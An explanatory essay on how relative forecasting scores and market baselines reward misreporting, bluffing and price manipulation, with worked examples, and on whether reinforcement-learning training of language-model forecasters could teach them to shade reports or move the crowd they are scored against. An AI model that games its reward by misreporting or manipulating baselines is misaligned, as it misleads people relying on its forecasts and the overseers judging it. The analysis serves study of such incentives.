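Most platforms score a forecast for as long as it stands. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time from a question's opening to its scheduled close, and Good Judgment Open uses daily scores. A report on the first day may therefore affect the baseline on many later days, after the forecaster has replaced it.

Suppose a question lasts five days and a forecaster is scored against a baseline that excludes her. She believes 0.80 throughout, and the others start at 0.60. Overnight after the first day, they move a quarter of the way towards whatever she reported, then stop updating. If she reports 0.80 from the start, her expected score is 0.04 on the first day and 0.0225 on each of the other four, a total of 0.13. If she reports 0.60 on the first day and 0.80 afterwards, her expected score is 0 on the first day and 0.04 on each later day, a total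 of 0.16. No other first-day report gives a higher expected total. Waiting until the second day to report also gives an expected total of 0.16.

An early misreport lowers her score once, but she benefits from it every day. If the question lasts ten days instead of five, her best opening report is about 0.03. That lowers her first-day score sharply, but it pulls the others' forecasts down to 0.46, and her total comes to 0.50 instead of the 0.24 she would earn by reporting honestly. This result depends on the others taking 0.03 seriously and then ignoring her jump to 0.80, which attentive forecasters would not do. The case for waiting requires much less credulity, since it assumes only that the others would have learned from her.

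### The dispute over relative scores

Much of this came up in an exchange between critics of forecasting platforms and a developer of one. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) listed ways in which tournaments reward the wrong behaviour. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which makes Good Judgment Open's software, replied with a defence of relative scores, posting as BenRoesch. The company also built Foretell, a forecasting platform whose successor has since closed, according to the research organisation RAND.

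The developer's main argument was that a relative score sends people to the questions where they can improve the crowd's forecast, which is what the people running a platform want. Skipping a question earns the same score as matching the crowd, so forecasters don't need to answer everything and gain nothing by copying. Those who are early and right collect points every day. The developer also thought that the incentives for choosing questions mattered much less than getting people to take part at all.

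Whether copying helps a forecaster's score depends on the baseline. The claim about copying is right for a yes-or-no question scored against a median, because matching the median earns zero, but it is wrong where the platform averages the others' scores, as the forecaster who reported 0.60 showed. The claim about early forecasts holds if nobody follows them. In the five-day example, an honest first-day report earns the forecaster 0.04 immediately, but it improves the forecasts she is scored against, which lowers her score by 0.0175 on each later day. By the third of those later days, she has lost more than she gained.

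In the discussion below Sempere's post, critics replied that a relative score leaves some useful work unrewarded. Someone who independently reaches the crowd's forecast makes it more robust against later mistakes but earns nothing. Forecasters also have little incentive to correct small errors on important questions. If the crowd gives a 3% chance that the Three Gorges Dam will fail and a forecaster is sure that it won't, she can expect to gain only 0.0009 by correcting the forecast, compared with 0.04 in the running example. One commenter described experiments that gave larger rewards for corrections on important questions. Multiplying rewards by a factor fixed in advance would not change a forecaster's best report.

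Another objection was that forecasters might confuse merely disagreeing with the crowd with being right when it is wrong, and so exaggerate their differences. A commenter answered that a proper score should correct this in the long run. But when the crowd average includes the forecaster's own forecast, she gains by understating her disagreement rather than exaggerating it.

Both sides agreed that forecasters have a reason to withhold evidence. The developer considered visible probabilities a safeguard, because readers can check a forecaster's comments against her own number. This exposes someone who argues for 0.40 while reporting 0.80, but not someone who shades her forecast, because then the number itself is misleading. A reader who takes 0.76 for her belief has no comment to compare it with. Others can also copy her forecast only because it is visible.

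## Market prices as baselines: repeated trades and trades made on the side

A forecaster's report is only part of the baseline in a crowd average, but a single trader in a prediction market can set the whole price, which becomes the next trader's baseline. If she trades only once, she can't influence her own baseline, which is the price she replaces, so she has no reason to misreport. This changes if she trades again after others have reacted to her, or if someone outside the market scores her forecasts against its price.

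### How a market scoring rule pays traders

The economist Robin Hanson devised the market scoring rule, which also paid the traders in the voting model. A trader who changes the price from r to p receives the new price's score and pays the old one's:

S(p, y) − S(r, y)

If the price in the running example is 0.60 and the forecaster moves it to her belief of 0.80, she expects a profit of 0.04, the same as her relative score against a crowd at 0.60. For a forecaster who trades once, honesty is best whatever the other traders do. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that this is because she does not control the old price's score.

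Each trader pays the score that the previous trader receives, so most of the payments cancel. The operator pays only the difference between the final price's score and the opening price's score. Under the Brier score, with an opening price of 0.50, this subsidy can't exceed 0.25, however many people trade. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) explain in *Gaming Prediction Markets* that without the subsidy, fully rational traders might never trade, because an offer to sell suggests to the buyer that the seller knows something.

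The rule can also run as an ordinary-looking market in contracts that pay 1 if the event happens. Under the Brier score, moving the price from r to p is the same as buying 2(p − r) contracts at an average price halfway between r and p. The forecaster who moves the price from 0.60 to 0.80 buys 0.4 contracts at an average of 0.70. She thinks they are worth 0.80 each, so her expected profit is again 0.04.

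### When the trader comes back

Researchers usually study repeated trading in a market with two traders and three rounds. Alice sets the price p₁, Bob replaces it with p₂, and Alice replaces that with p₃. Unlike the voters in the earlier model, these traders can't affect the event. If the opening price is p₀, Alice's total payoff is

[S(p₁, y) − S(p₀, y)] + [S(p₃, y) − S(p₂, y)].

Her incentive to misreport comes from the term −S(p₂, y), since she can't change p₀ and has no reason to misreport on her last trade. Bob's price, p₂, is her baseline in the third round, and it depends on p₁ because Bob learns, or thinks he learns, from her price.

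Suppose Alice believes 0.80 throughout and the price opens at 0.60. Bob, who knows nothing that she doesn't, gives her price a quarter of the weight and 0.60 the rest. Her expected total under the Brier score is then

(p₀ − q)² − (p₁ − q)² + (p₂ − q)².

The first term is fixed. The other two terms together equal the relative score of a forecaster who makes up a quarter of a crowd average, where Alice's first price is the report and Bob's price is the baseline. Her best first price is therefore 0.76, as before, which raises her expected total from 0.0625 to 0.0640.

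Bob usually does know something that Alice doesn't, and she can use what his price reveals when she trades again. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, shows that her problem then has a simple form. Her total payoff equals

[S(p₃, y) − S(p₀, y)] − [S(p₂, y) − S(p₁, y)],

and the second bracket is Bob's profit. As long as Bob's price reveals what he knows, Alice's last price combines both traders' information whatever she did in the first round. The first bracket is then out of her hands, and she does best by making Bob's expected profit as small as possible. Whether she should be honest depends on whether the truth helps Bob or leaves him with little to add.

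### When honesty, silence or bluffing pays

Suppose the event is that two fair coins both land heads. Alice sees one coin, Bob sees the other, and the price opens at 0.25. Alice sees tails, so she knows the event can't happen. If she moves the price to 0, she earns 0.0625 under the Brier score and nothing afterwards.

If she doesn't trade, Bob relies on his own coin. Half the time he has heads and raises the price to 0.50, and she earns 0.25 by lowering it to 0, so she earns 0.125 on average. She could instead bluff by raising the price to 0.50, as if she had seen heads. She loses 0.1875 on that trade, but if Bob has heads and believes her, he raises the price to 1 and she earns 1 by lowering it to 0. Her expected total from bluffing is 0.3125.

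Suppose instead that an event has a 50% chance, and that Alice and Bob each receive a tip that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Alice's tip is that the event will happen. The table shows her expected total under the Brier score in both cases, assuming that Bob believes any price she sets and infers nothing from her silence.

| Alice's first trade | Two coins, hers is tails | Two tips, hers is "yes" |
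|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0625 | 0.0900 |
| None | 0.1250 | 0.0424 |
| As if she had seen the opposite | 0.3125 | −0.0754 |

The tips overlap, so Alice's tip loses some of its value once Bob has traded on his, and she should trade on it first. The coins complement each other, meaning each is worth more to someone who also knows the other, so she gains by waiting. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an extreme example in which the event is that the two coins differ. Neither coin alone changes the probability from 50%, so the price can stay at 0.50 even though the two traders together know the answer.

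Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the log score. If the traders' signals are independent once the outcome is given, as the two tips are, honest trading is the only equilibrium. If the signals are independent before the outcome is given, as the coins are, honest trading is not an equilibrium, except in degenerate cases. The results extend to any finite number of traders, because one can treat everyone who trades between Alice's two visits as a single trader, Bob.

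They illustrate the first case with a market on whether a manufacturer used good or poor materials. One customer's product breaking in its first month is evidence about the materials, but once the materials are known, it gives no further evidence about another customer's product. Their example of the second case is an election in which each trader knows only her own vote. The votes are independent and together determine the winner.

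A forecast may fit neither description. Wellman, Hong and Page (2012), in *The Structure of Signals*, distinguish signals that the outcome produces, such as imprecise measurements of it, from signals that are partial views of its causes. As an example of the second kind, two people might estimate a car's value, one from its age and mileage and the other from its condition. Yes-or-no signals of this kind can almost never be independent given the outcome. Forecasters who look at different causes of a war or a recession may well have such signals, so the result that guarantees honesty would not cover them. They would not necessarily bluff, since their information may also overlap, and the two cases that Chen and colleagues solve leave many others open.

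### What happens when Bob expects a bluff

The bluff in the table works so well because Bob believes it. Chen and colleagues also solve a version of the coin game in which Bob knows that Alice may bluff. This version uses the log score, and Alice can only trade honestly or pretend to have heads. With fair coins, their formula implies that she bluffs a third of the time when she sees tails. If Bob has heads, he then raises the price only to 0.75. At that price, bluffing and honesty earn her the same amount, about 0.29, so she has no reason to change how often she bluffs.

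Alice can still profit from controlling how much Bob learns, even if she can't fool him on average. Anunrojwong and colleagues compare the ordinary market with one in which she must announce a rule for turning her information into a signal, and then keep to it. They prove that her best rule under commitment is also, to within a negligible amount, part of an equilibrium in the ordinary market. In the coin game under the Brier score, her best rule is to reveal nothing. If Bob infers from her signal that she has heads with probability a, he expects a profit of a²/4. Because this curve bends upwards, any information she gives him raises his average profit, so she minimizes it by revealing nothing, which leaves a at one half.

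The best strategy is sometimes between full honesty and complete silence. Kong and Schoenebeck cite their own earlier work, in which a trader with a single bit of information does best to reveal part of it immediately and the rest at the end.

In a market with a known last round, these strategies mainly delay information. Alice reveals what she knows in her final trade, so people who use only the closing price aren't harmed, but anyone who needs the price earlier may be misled. Chen and colleagues show that when there is no fixed last round and signals are independent, no equilibrium reveals all the information in a finite number of trades.

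### The choice of score and the timing of rewards

In earlier sections, switching from one proper score to another changed a distortion but didn't remove it. In repeated trading, the choice of score can determine whether there is a distortion. Suppose Alice, with her 80% tip, raises the price to 0.95 instead of 0.80, and Bob assumes she is reporting honestly. Her expected total falls from 0.193 to 0.172 under the log score, but rises from 0.090 to 0.103 under the Brier score, because she gains more by correcting Bob's inflated price than she loses by inflating it.

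If Bob knew that Alice had only one such tip, he would realise that she couldn't honestly believe 0.95. He can't detect a lie this way when her information could support any forecast. Ban studies this situation for forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a company's earnings, where the traders' signals follow a normal distribution. Under the log score, traders have no incentive to lie unless the errors in their two signals are too strongly correlated. Under the quadratic score, the continuous counterpart of the Brier score, they always have an incentive to lie, although for some correlations only a sufficiently large lie benefits them.

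Ban also describes an expert who receives one clue on Sunday and another on Tuesday, while the public receives one on Monday. Each clue is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same unknown amount, so anyone who sees both a high clue and a low one can average them to find the exact answer. If the expert reveals the first clue, the public has a 50% chance of finding the answer on Monday. If the expert says nothing, the expert has a 75% chance of being able to announce it on Tuesday. Under the log score, an exact answer can earn an unlimited amount, so the expert does better by staying silent until Tuesday.

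Chen and colleagues and Ban both suggest paying less for later trades. In the coin game with the Brier score, multiplying Alice's third-round profit by anything below one half makes an honest first trade her best choice, even if Bob would believe a lie. No such multiplier works under the log score, because correcting a price of 1 to 0 earns her an infinite amount. Ban discounts each price's score according to when a trader set it, instead of discounting the whole trade's profit. With normally distributed signals, a steep enough discount restores prompt, honest trading under both scores unless the signals are perfectly correlated.

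### A private forecast and a trade on the side

So far the trader's report has been the price itself. Suppose instead that a forecaster submits a private report p to a tournament, which scores it against a market price b, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark does. Traders in the market can't see p, so b does not depend on it. Her best report is therefore q whatever the price, and its expected relative score is (b − q)².

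She still prefers a worse baseline, and she can create one if she can trade in the market. In the running example, selling contracts until the price falls from 0.60 to 0.55 raises her expected relative score from 0.0400 to 0.0625. This gain of 0.0225 is fifteen times what she could get by shading her report in a crowd where she had a quarter of the weight. Shading makes a report less accurate, but here she still reports her true belief, so someone who examined only her forecasts would find nothing wrong with them.

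The limit on this manipulation is the cost of the trade. She is selling contracts at an average of 0.575 when she thinks they are worth 0.80. Suppose the market pays L times the Brier score and the tournament's relative score is worth K per point to her. If nobody else trades, c is the price before she trades and b is the price the tournament records, her total payoff is

K[S(p, y) − S(b, y)] + L[S(b, y) − S(c, y)].

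The price b appears only in the term (L − K)S(b, y). If K equals L, the gain in the tournament and the loss in the market cancel whatever the outcome. If L is larger, she does best to trade honestly and move the price to 0.80. She then expects a relative score of zero, but her trading profit more than makes up for it.

If K is larger, she wants the price to be as wrong as possible. With K = 1 and L = 0.5, pushing the price to 0.55 raises her expected total from 0.040 to 0.051, and pushing it to 0 raises her total to 0.34. So the market protects the tournament only if her stake in the tournament is smaller than the market's scale. Other traders would probably respond to an absurd price before it reached 0, but in this calculation there is no modest push at which she would choose to stop.

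The same comparison works roughly for markets with other pricing rules. If it takes N one-dollar contracts to move the price by those five points, she expects to lose about $0.225N on them. She profits from the push if K is more than ten times N. For example, with $1,000 at stake per point of relative score, she profits if she can move the price that far by selling fewer than 100 contracts.

This assumes she keeps her position until the event resolves, but she could buy the contracts back once the tournament has recorded the price. Under a market scoring rule, moving the price from 0.60 to 0.55 and back costs nothing if nobody trades in between, because the payments cancel. She could also continue to 0.80 and earn the same profit as if she had gone there directly. But if other traders restore the price to 0.60 before she trades back, she cannot recover the loss on her first trade. A quick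 correction by other traders thus shortens the manipulation and also raises its cost.

### How long a push lasts

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on Manifold, a site where users trade mostly with a play currency called mana. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they selected 817 yes-or-no markets and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In one group they bought enough "yes" contracts to raise the price by five percentage points, in another they bought enough "no" contracts to lower it by five, and they left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

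Prices change for many reasons, and a study of a past manipulation has no record of what the price would have been without it. Here, because assignment was random, the difference between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups, adjusted for prices just before the bets, measures the effect of the bets. The effect started at 10 points, and the table shows how it shrank and what the same rate of decline would mean for the forecaster who pushed the price to 0.55.

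| Time since the trade | Gap between the two groups | Price in the example | Expected relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 0.550 | 0.0625 |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 0.563 | 0.0564 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 0.566 | 0.0550 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 0.572 | 0.0520 |

More than half of the gap remained after 60 days. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard error at that point was 1.4 points. Without the 46 markets that had already resolved, the gap was 5.9 points.

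The last two columns assume that upward and downward pushes fade equally. After a week, upward pushes had left prices about 4.3 points higher than in the untouched markets, and downward pushes had left them about 3.1 points lower. Rasooly and Rozzi could not rule out that the true effects were symmetric. By 60 days, the downward pushes had left prices only 1.2 points lower, which is indistinguishable from no effect, or 2.6 points lower among unresolved markets. The evidence that a push lasts two months is therefore stronger for upward and downward pushes combined than for a downward push like the one in the example.

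Their model suggests why other traders don't undo the whole push. Traders are risk-averse and have limited money, so each will bet only so much against a price that looks wrong. In a simulation with eleven traders, the price recovered only about 40% of the way. With more traders, it recovered faster and further. When traders revised their beliefs to match the price completely, it did not recover at all, because the temporary push had changed what they believed, as it does with the followers in a crowd average.

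Price reversion varied across the experimental markets in ways that fit the model. After a week, prices had reverted by 33% in markets with at least the median number of traders, by 17% in markets with fewer, and by 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders. Reversion was 47% for questions that also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could check the price against another forecast, and 23% for other questions. Prices also reverted faster in markets with recent trading. Only the difference for recent trading was significant at the 5% level, and Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random. Some of the effect remained after a week in every subgroup they examined.

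### The follow-up and the earlier studies

Traders could not convert mana into dollars, which might explain why they left mistakes uncorrected. They had some incentive to correct them, because they could donate their winnings to charity at a rate of 100 mana to the dollar. When Manifold announced that donated mana would be worth a tenth as much, weekly donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold before the change.

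Manifold later introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at close to face value, minus a 5% withdrawal fee. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 of these markets between December 2024 and February 2025, pushing prices by four points and using no control group. The gap again started to close, but prices remained higher in the "yes" group on each of the six days with complete data. Reversion seemed faster than in the main experiment, although the sample was too small to establish this. Among markets with trading in the previous 24 hours, reversion was similar, at 43% with the cash currency and 51% with mana.

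The follow-up also reports the cost of manipulation, which averaged $15.72 per trade and reached $175 for the largest. A forecaster who spent the average amount to push a price from 0.60 to 0.56 would buy "no" contracts at about $0.42 each, which she believes are worth $0.20. She would expect to lose about $8.20 and gain 0.0176 in relative score, so the trade would be worthwhile if she valued a point of relative score at more than about $470. In small markets, a modest tournament prize could be enough to justify the trade.

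Earlier research was more reassuring. Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded in a 2004 review that attempted manipulation had little effect on prices beyond a short transition. Colin Camerer had placed random bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and their effect disappeared within roughly 20 minutes. Rhode and Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and also found that prices recovered.

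These results don't necessarily conflict with the Manifold experiment. Camerer withdrew his bets, and people who bet regularly on horses may agree fairly closely on what the odds should be, which would make a false price easier to recognise. Fifteen bets on two related markets also give a much less precise estimate of long-term effects than bets on 817 separate markets. The Manifold experiment is better evidence that small pushes can last, but it doesn't show that they usually last in markets unlike Manifold's.

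### Larger markets and shorter pushes

The main experiment excluded any market in which pushing the price five points would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2. The markets had an average of 27 traders at the time of the bets. Polymarket handled about $7 billion of trades in 2024. Results from play-money markets of this size can't show how far a given sum would move a major election market, or how quickly professional traders would correct the price.

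The differences among the Manifold markets suggest that busier markets resist manipulation better, but Rasooly and Rozzi give two reasons why a manipulated price change of a given size might last longer in a very large market. Reversing it would take more money, which traders with limited funds might not want to risk, and traders might think that such an expensive trade came from someone with inside information. Rasooly and Rozzi did not test either idea. They also made only one trade in each market, and suspect that someone who traded repeatedly and varied the amounts could have a larger effect.

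A forecaster who wants to worsen her baseline may not need to move the price for long. If she knows when the tournament will record the price, she can trade just before then, and even an effect as brief as the one Camerer found at the racetrack could be long enough. If the tournament averages the price over several weeks, she needs it to stay wrong for much longer. Neither Manifold experiment measured how much it costs to move the price in a large market for a few minutes, which is what matters most when the baseline is a single recorded price.

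## Whether training on a relative score teaches a model to move the baseline

A human forecaster or trader can work out that moving the baseline would benefit them. A language model trained on forecasting scores can learn to move it without that reasoning, because training changes the model's habits according to the rewards its earlier forecasts received. It will learn to do so only if moving the baseline changes those rewards. In most current training, the model's forecasts can't move the baseline, because the questions have already resolved and the crowd's forecasts on them are already recorded.

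### How policy-gradient training works

Developers often train forecasting models with policy gradient methods, a form of reinforcement learning. The model reads a question, writes its reasoning and ends with a probability. It picks its words partly at random, so it may report 0.76 on one attempt and 0.80 on the next. The training program computes a reward for each attempt and adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely.

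Write π(p) for the chance that the model ends with report p, and R(p) for the reward. The expected reward is Σ π(p)R(p), and its slope in the model's parameters, or gradient, is

Σ R(p)∇π(p) = E[R(p) ∇ln π(p)].

The program can estimate the right-hand side from a sample of attempts. If it first subtracts a number B that does not depend on p, the expected gradient changes by

−B Σ ∇π(p) = −B ∇Σ π(p) = −B ∇1 = 0.

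The probabilities of all possible reports add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so subtracting B has no effect on average. Machine-learning researchers call B a baseline too, and subtract it to make the gradient estimate less noisy. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that B may even be random, as long as it is independent of the model's response given the question.

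The score of a recorded crowd forecast c meets this condition. It depends on the outcome, but the model's attempt can change neither c nor the outcome of a resolved question. (If the event could still respond to the report, S(c, y) would depend on the report through y, even with c fixed.)

Suppose events like the one in the running example happen 80% of the time, and a model reports 0.76 or 0.80 with equal probability. If one parameter sets the log odds between the two reports, the expected gradient is a quarter of the difference between their expected rewards. The table compares three Brier rewards. The last uses a crowd average in which the model's report has a quarter of the weight.

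| Reward | Expected reward for 0.76 | Expected reward for 0.80 | Expected gradient towards 0.80 | Standard deviation of one attempt's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | −0.1616 | −0.1600 | +0.00040 | 0.138 |
| Relative to a recorded crowd at 0.60 | 0.0384 | 0.0400 | +0.00040 | 0.075 |
| Relative to a live crowd average | 0.0240 | 0.0225 | −0.00038 | 0.056 |

Subtracting the recorded crowd's score nearly halves the noise without changing the expected gradient. Subtracting the live average's score instead trains the model away from the honest report.

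### Groups of attempts at the same question

Many forecasting projects use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at each question, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt. If the rewards are relative to a recorded crowd, every one of them contains the same −S(c, y), and so does their average. Attempt i is left with

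[S(pᵢ, y) − S(c, y)] − [average of S(pⱼ, y) − S(c, y)] = S(pᵢ, y) − average of S(pⱼ, y).

The crowd's score cancels in every update, not just on average. A developer who switched from an absolute score to this kind of relative score, with the same random numbers, would end up with exactly the same model. The switch would not reduce noise either, because subtracting the group average already does that.

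The group average depends slightly on each attempt, because it includes that attempt's own reward. In a group of N attempts, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N but doesn't change its direction, because the other attempts' rewards don't depend on this one. Including a forecaster's own score in a platform's average likewise changes only the scale.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, treat this shrinkage as a bias worth removing, whereas Han and Hu regard it as harmless because developers can compensate by adjusting the learning rate. They consider different situations. Liu and colleagues train a model to revise computer code over several rounds, and fewer valid attempts survive into later rounds, so group sizes vary. A group of eight keeps seven-eighths of its signal but a group of two keeps only half, so no single learning rate corrects both. They remove the bias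 by comparing each attempt with the average of the others.

The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this does change which report the training favours. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, prove that with large groups the division acts as if each outcome's probability had been divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier score, when the attempts differ only slightly, that spread is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. A model that correctly reports 0.80 is therefore pushed towards

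(0.8/0.2) / (0.8/0.2 + 0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.94,

and this target rises further as the model moves. (A small constant that the program adds to the standard deviation weakens the effect once the attempts are nearly identical.)

In the *ALPHABET* experiments, models trained with the division became overconfident and their probability scores worsened, while they picked the right answer about as often as before. The division caused this, as with the skill score that Gneiting and Raftery warn about. An observer could mistake the overconfidence for outcome influence, which led to a report of 0.95 in the running example, but these models trained on resolved questions and could not have influenced anything.

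### A biased estimate and a changed reward

The proof that B has no effect fails if B depends on the report. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) explains that B then can't be taken outside the sum over the model's possible actions, so the term containing B need not be zero. Training then follows the gradient of the expected value of R(p) − B(p) instead of R(p).

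If the developer wanted to maximise R and subtracted B only to reduce noise, the program's estimate is biased. Thomas and Brunskill show how to correct this bias. The program learns to predict the reward left after the subtraction, then adds B back when it computes the update.

If the developer chose a relative score against a live crowd as the reward, the gradient of −0.00038 in the table is correct. The best report under that reward is 0.76, and a more accurate estimate of the gradient would only move the model to 0.76 sooner.

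Biased estimates can also produce something that looks like shading. Training programs often use attempts from a slightly outdated copy of the model. They correct for this by weighting each attempt by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old copy, and they usually limit how large the ratio can be. Han and Hu show that when a program limits this ratio, subtracting a constant from the reward can change the expected update.

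Suppose the old copy chose 0.76 and 0.80 equally often, while the current model chooses 0.80 four times out of five. The ratios of the current model's probabilities to the old copy's are 0.4 for 0.76 and 1.6 for 0.80, and the program caps the second at 1.2. Without group averaging, the expected update is +0.0067 for the absolute score and −0.0013 for the score relative to a recorded crowd at 0.60. The correct value is +0.0003 for both. The negative update pushes the model towards 0.76, as a live crowd would have, even though the recorded crowd's forecast never moved. Group averaging would have cancelled the crowd's score before the weighting, though Han and Hu find that capped ratios for individual words can cause other biases.

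### Training against a live crowd

A developer could actually change the reward by publishing a model's forecasts, letting the crowd respond, and rewarding the model with its relative score. Whether the model learns to exploit the crowd's response depends on how many of its attempts are each shown to a separate crowd.

Suppose the model posts one forecast per question and the program compares its reward with a prediction based on the question alone. The expected gradient is the one in the table's last row, so the model learns to shade, but very slowly. With the error rates behind the earlier figure of 1,600 questions, it would take roughly 130,000 questions like this one to establish the gradient's direction. Single attempts are just as poor at teaching a model to prefer 0.80 to 0.76 under an absolute score, so the slow learning is not a special protection against shading.

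With GRPO, by contrast, if the model makes eight attempts and posts one, all eight are scored against the single forecast the crowd reaches after reacting to that post. The crowd's score therefore cancels, as it does with a recorded crowd. The posted attempt made the baseline worse, but it gets no more credit for this than the seven unposted attempts.

Group averaging also removes most of the reward for influencing the event. The posted attempt may make the event more predictable, but the other seven attempts are scored on the same outcome and benefit almost as much. When the attempts are nearly alike, the other attempts act as the baseline in the earlier formula for a forecaster who moves the outcome but not the baseline. Under that formula, the best report is the honest fixed point (0.80 in the example) instead of 0.95. Hudson's joint scores use the same mechanism when a model competes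 with a copy of itself.

These cancellations disappear if each attempt meets a separate crowd, which could happen if a developer used other language models to simulate the crowd and reran the simulation for each attempt. The attempt at 0.76 would then be scored against a baseline of 0.64 and the attempt at 0.80 against a baseline of 0.65, so the group comparison would favour the first. Comparing the two reports on the same question also removes much of the noise. About 1,600 questions would be enough to detect the difference, and current training sets can be that large. For group-based training, a realistic simulated crowd therefore poses a greater risk than a real one that sees only one forecast.

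### How the incentive could arise without a live gradient

Hudson lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if no one trains it on the effects of its forecasts: selection among models, development without gradients, search over possible reports, and generalisation from historical data. Hudson discusses influence on outcomes, but all four could also apply to baselines.

Selection only requires someone to compare finished models and keep the best. If every model answers the same recorded questions, subtracting the crowd's total score from each leaves their order unchanged. On a live platform the order may change, because an honest model, like a trusted human forecaster, gets a lower relative score when the crowd learns from it. Suppose one honest model moved the crowd by a quarter, another had no effect on it, and each faced its own copy of the crowd. About 30 questions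 would be enough to tell these two apart, compared with 1,600 to tell an honest model from one that shades its forecasts. A company that kept the model with the best relative score would therefore favour models that others don't learn from, perhaps because they explain themselves badly, long before it favoured subtle misreporting.

Hudson's examples of selection are economic competition and population-based training, in which developers train many models side by side and let the more successful ones replace the others. If developers selected models by trial and error, without gradients, the result would again depend on whether the candidates interacted with a live crowd.

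More directly, a model may search by comparing several possible reports and choosing the one with the highest expected score, either because its designers built it to or because it learned to. To choose 0.76, it needs to know that the crowd average will include its report, and roughly with what weight. A model that had learned to predict relative scores only from records wouldn't know this, because in the records the crowd's forecast stays the same whatever the model reports. Its search would therefore choose 0.80.

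Generalisation from historical data to deployment is the hardest route to rule out. On resolved questions, a model that aims to be accurate and one that aims to beat the crowd by as much as possible give the same reports and receive the same rewards. They behave differently only once the crowd can react. Policy-gradient algebra can't determine which aim a model would carry into deployment, because both fit the training data equally well. But under GRPO, relative and absolute rewards produce the same updates, so choosing a relative reward doesn't make the aim of beating the crowd any more likely. The model would have to learn that aim elsewhere, for instance from a prompt that explains how a tournament will score it.

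### What developers train on now

Published forecasting projects generally train on an absolute score, if they use a score at all, and calculate the relative score afterwards. In *ALPHABET*, Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 1,028 resolved Polymarket events. The reward was the negative Brier score plus a penalty for badly formatted output. They also compared the model's log score with the market's on later events. This relative score improved from −0.73 to −0.40, although the model was not trained on it. This is to be expected, because the market's score on the test questions was the same before and after training.

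The questions came from an environment that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, built by pairing resolved Polymarket events with dated news. They too use market-relative scores only for evaluation, and they never show the prices to the models. Their one training experiment had a smaller model imitate a larger model's research and forecasts, so it involved no reward. None of the twelve models they tested matched the market. The best had a Brier score of 0.546, where lower is better, against 0.498 for the market. (These figures add up the squared errors over all possible answers, so they are higher than the yes-or-no scores used elsewhere.)

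In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on 7,076 resolved questions with each of five strictly proper scores, including the Brier and log scores. All five reward honesty, but the resulting forecasters differed noticeably. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.043 after training on the log score and 0.095 after training on a score that concentrates on errors near 50%. The main comparison used one training run per score, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Even so, two rewards with the same best report can produce different models. Subtracting a recorded crowd's score under GRPO is an exception, because it leaves every update unchanged.

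Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, rewarded a model with one minus its squared error on 2,113 Polymarket questions, and hid the market price during training. In a separate test, they let models look up the price. The models' forecasts then scored about as well as the crowd's, with Brier scores from 0.186 to 0.215 compared with the crowd's 0.189, and no model reliably beat the crowd. Hiding the price worsened scores on the same questions by 0.055 to 0.075 for the leading commercial models and by about 0.04 for the smaller model that Afifi and colleagues trained, which is stronger evidence that the models relied on the price than the similar scores alone.

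While these models could see the price, a relative score would have been of little use for judging any model's research. If many models like these joined a forecasting platform, they could also strengthen baseline influence, because they would act like the followers in a large crowd described earlier.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a forecaster on grades from another language model instead of a forecasting score. The grader assesses each stage of the forecaster's research on criteria such as the quality of its evidence, and isn't given the event's outcome. The paper subtracts the model's squared error from the market's only to evaluate the results, and its best model scored −0.012. A grader that isn't given the outcome or the market's score can't directly reward a model for making either more favourable, although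 it may reward reasoning that only looks sound.

None of these systems trains on a relative score against a live or recorded crowd. The models in Hudson's toy experiments trained on a relative score, but against versions of themselves.

A developer adopting a relative reward would also have to decide what score to give a missing forecast. Afifi and colleagues give 0.55 for not submitting, whereas a calibrated forecast can expect at least 0.75, so the model learns to answer. If a missing forecast instead received a relative score of zero, as on Good Judgment Open, models that do worse than the market on average would learn not to submit. The crowd's score would no longer cancel within a group, because it would be part of the reward only for attempts that ended in a forecast. Relative scores could therefore change a model's behaviour even when its forecasts influence nothing.

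### Market prices as labels

The market price can also replace the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a single outcome is a noisy signal of a probability. A forecaster who gives a die a one-in-six chance of showing a six is right, but a reckless forecast of 100% scores higher whenever a six comes up.

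*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) avoids this noise by treating the current price of each of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions as the correct answer. After GRPO training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This shows that it had become better at predicting prices, though not necessarily events. If the price in the running example is 0.60, a forecast of 0.60 earns the highest reward, even if the model has good reasons to believe 0.80.

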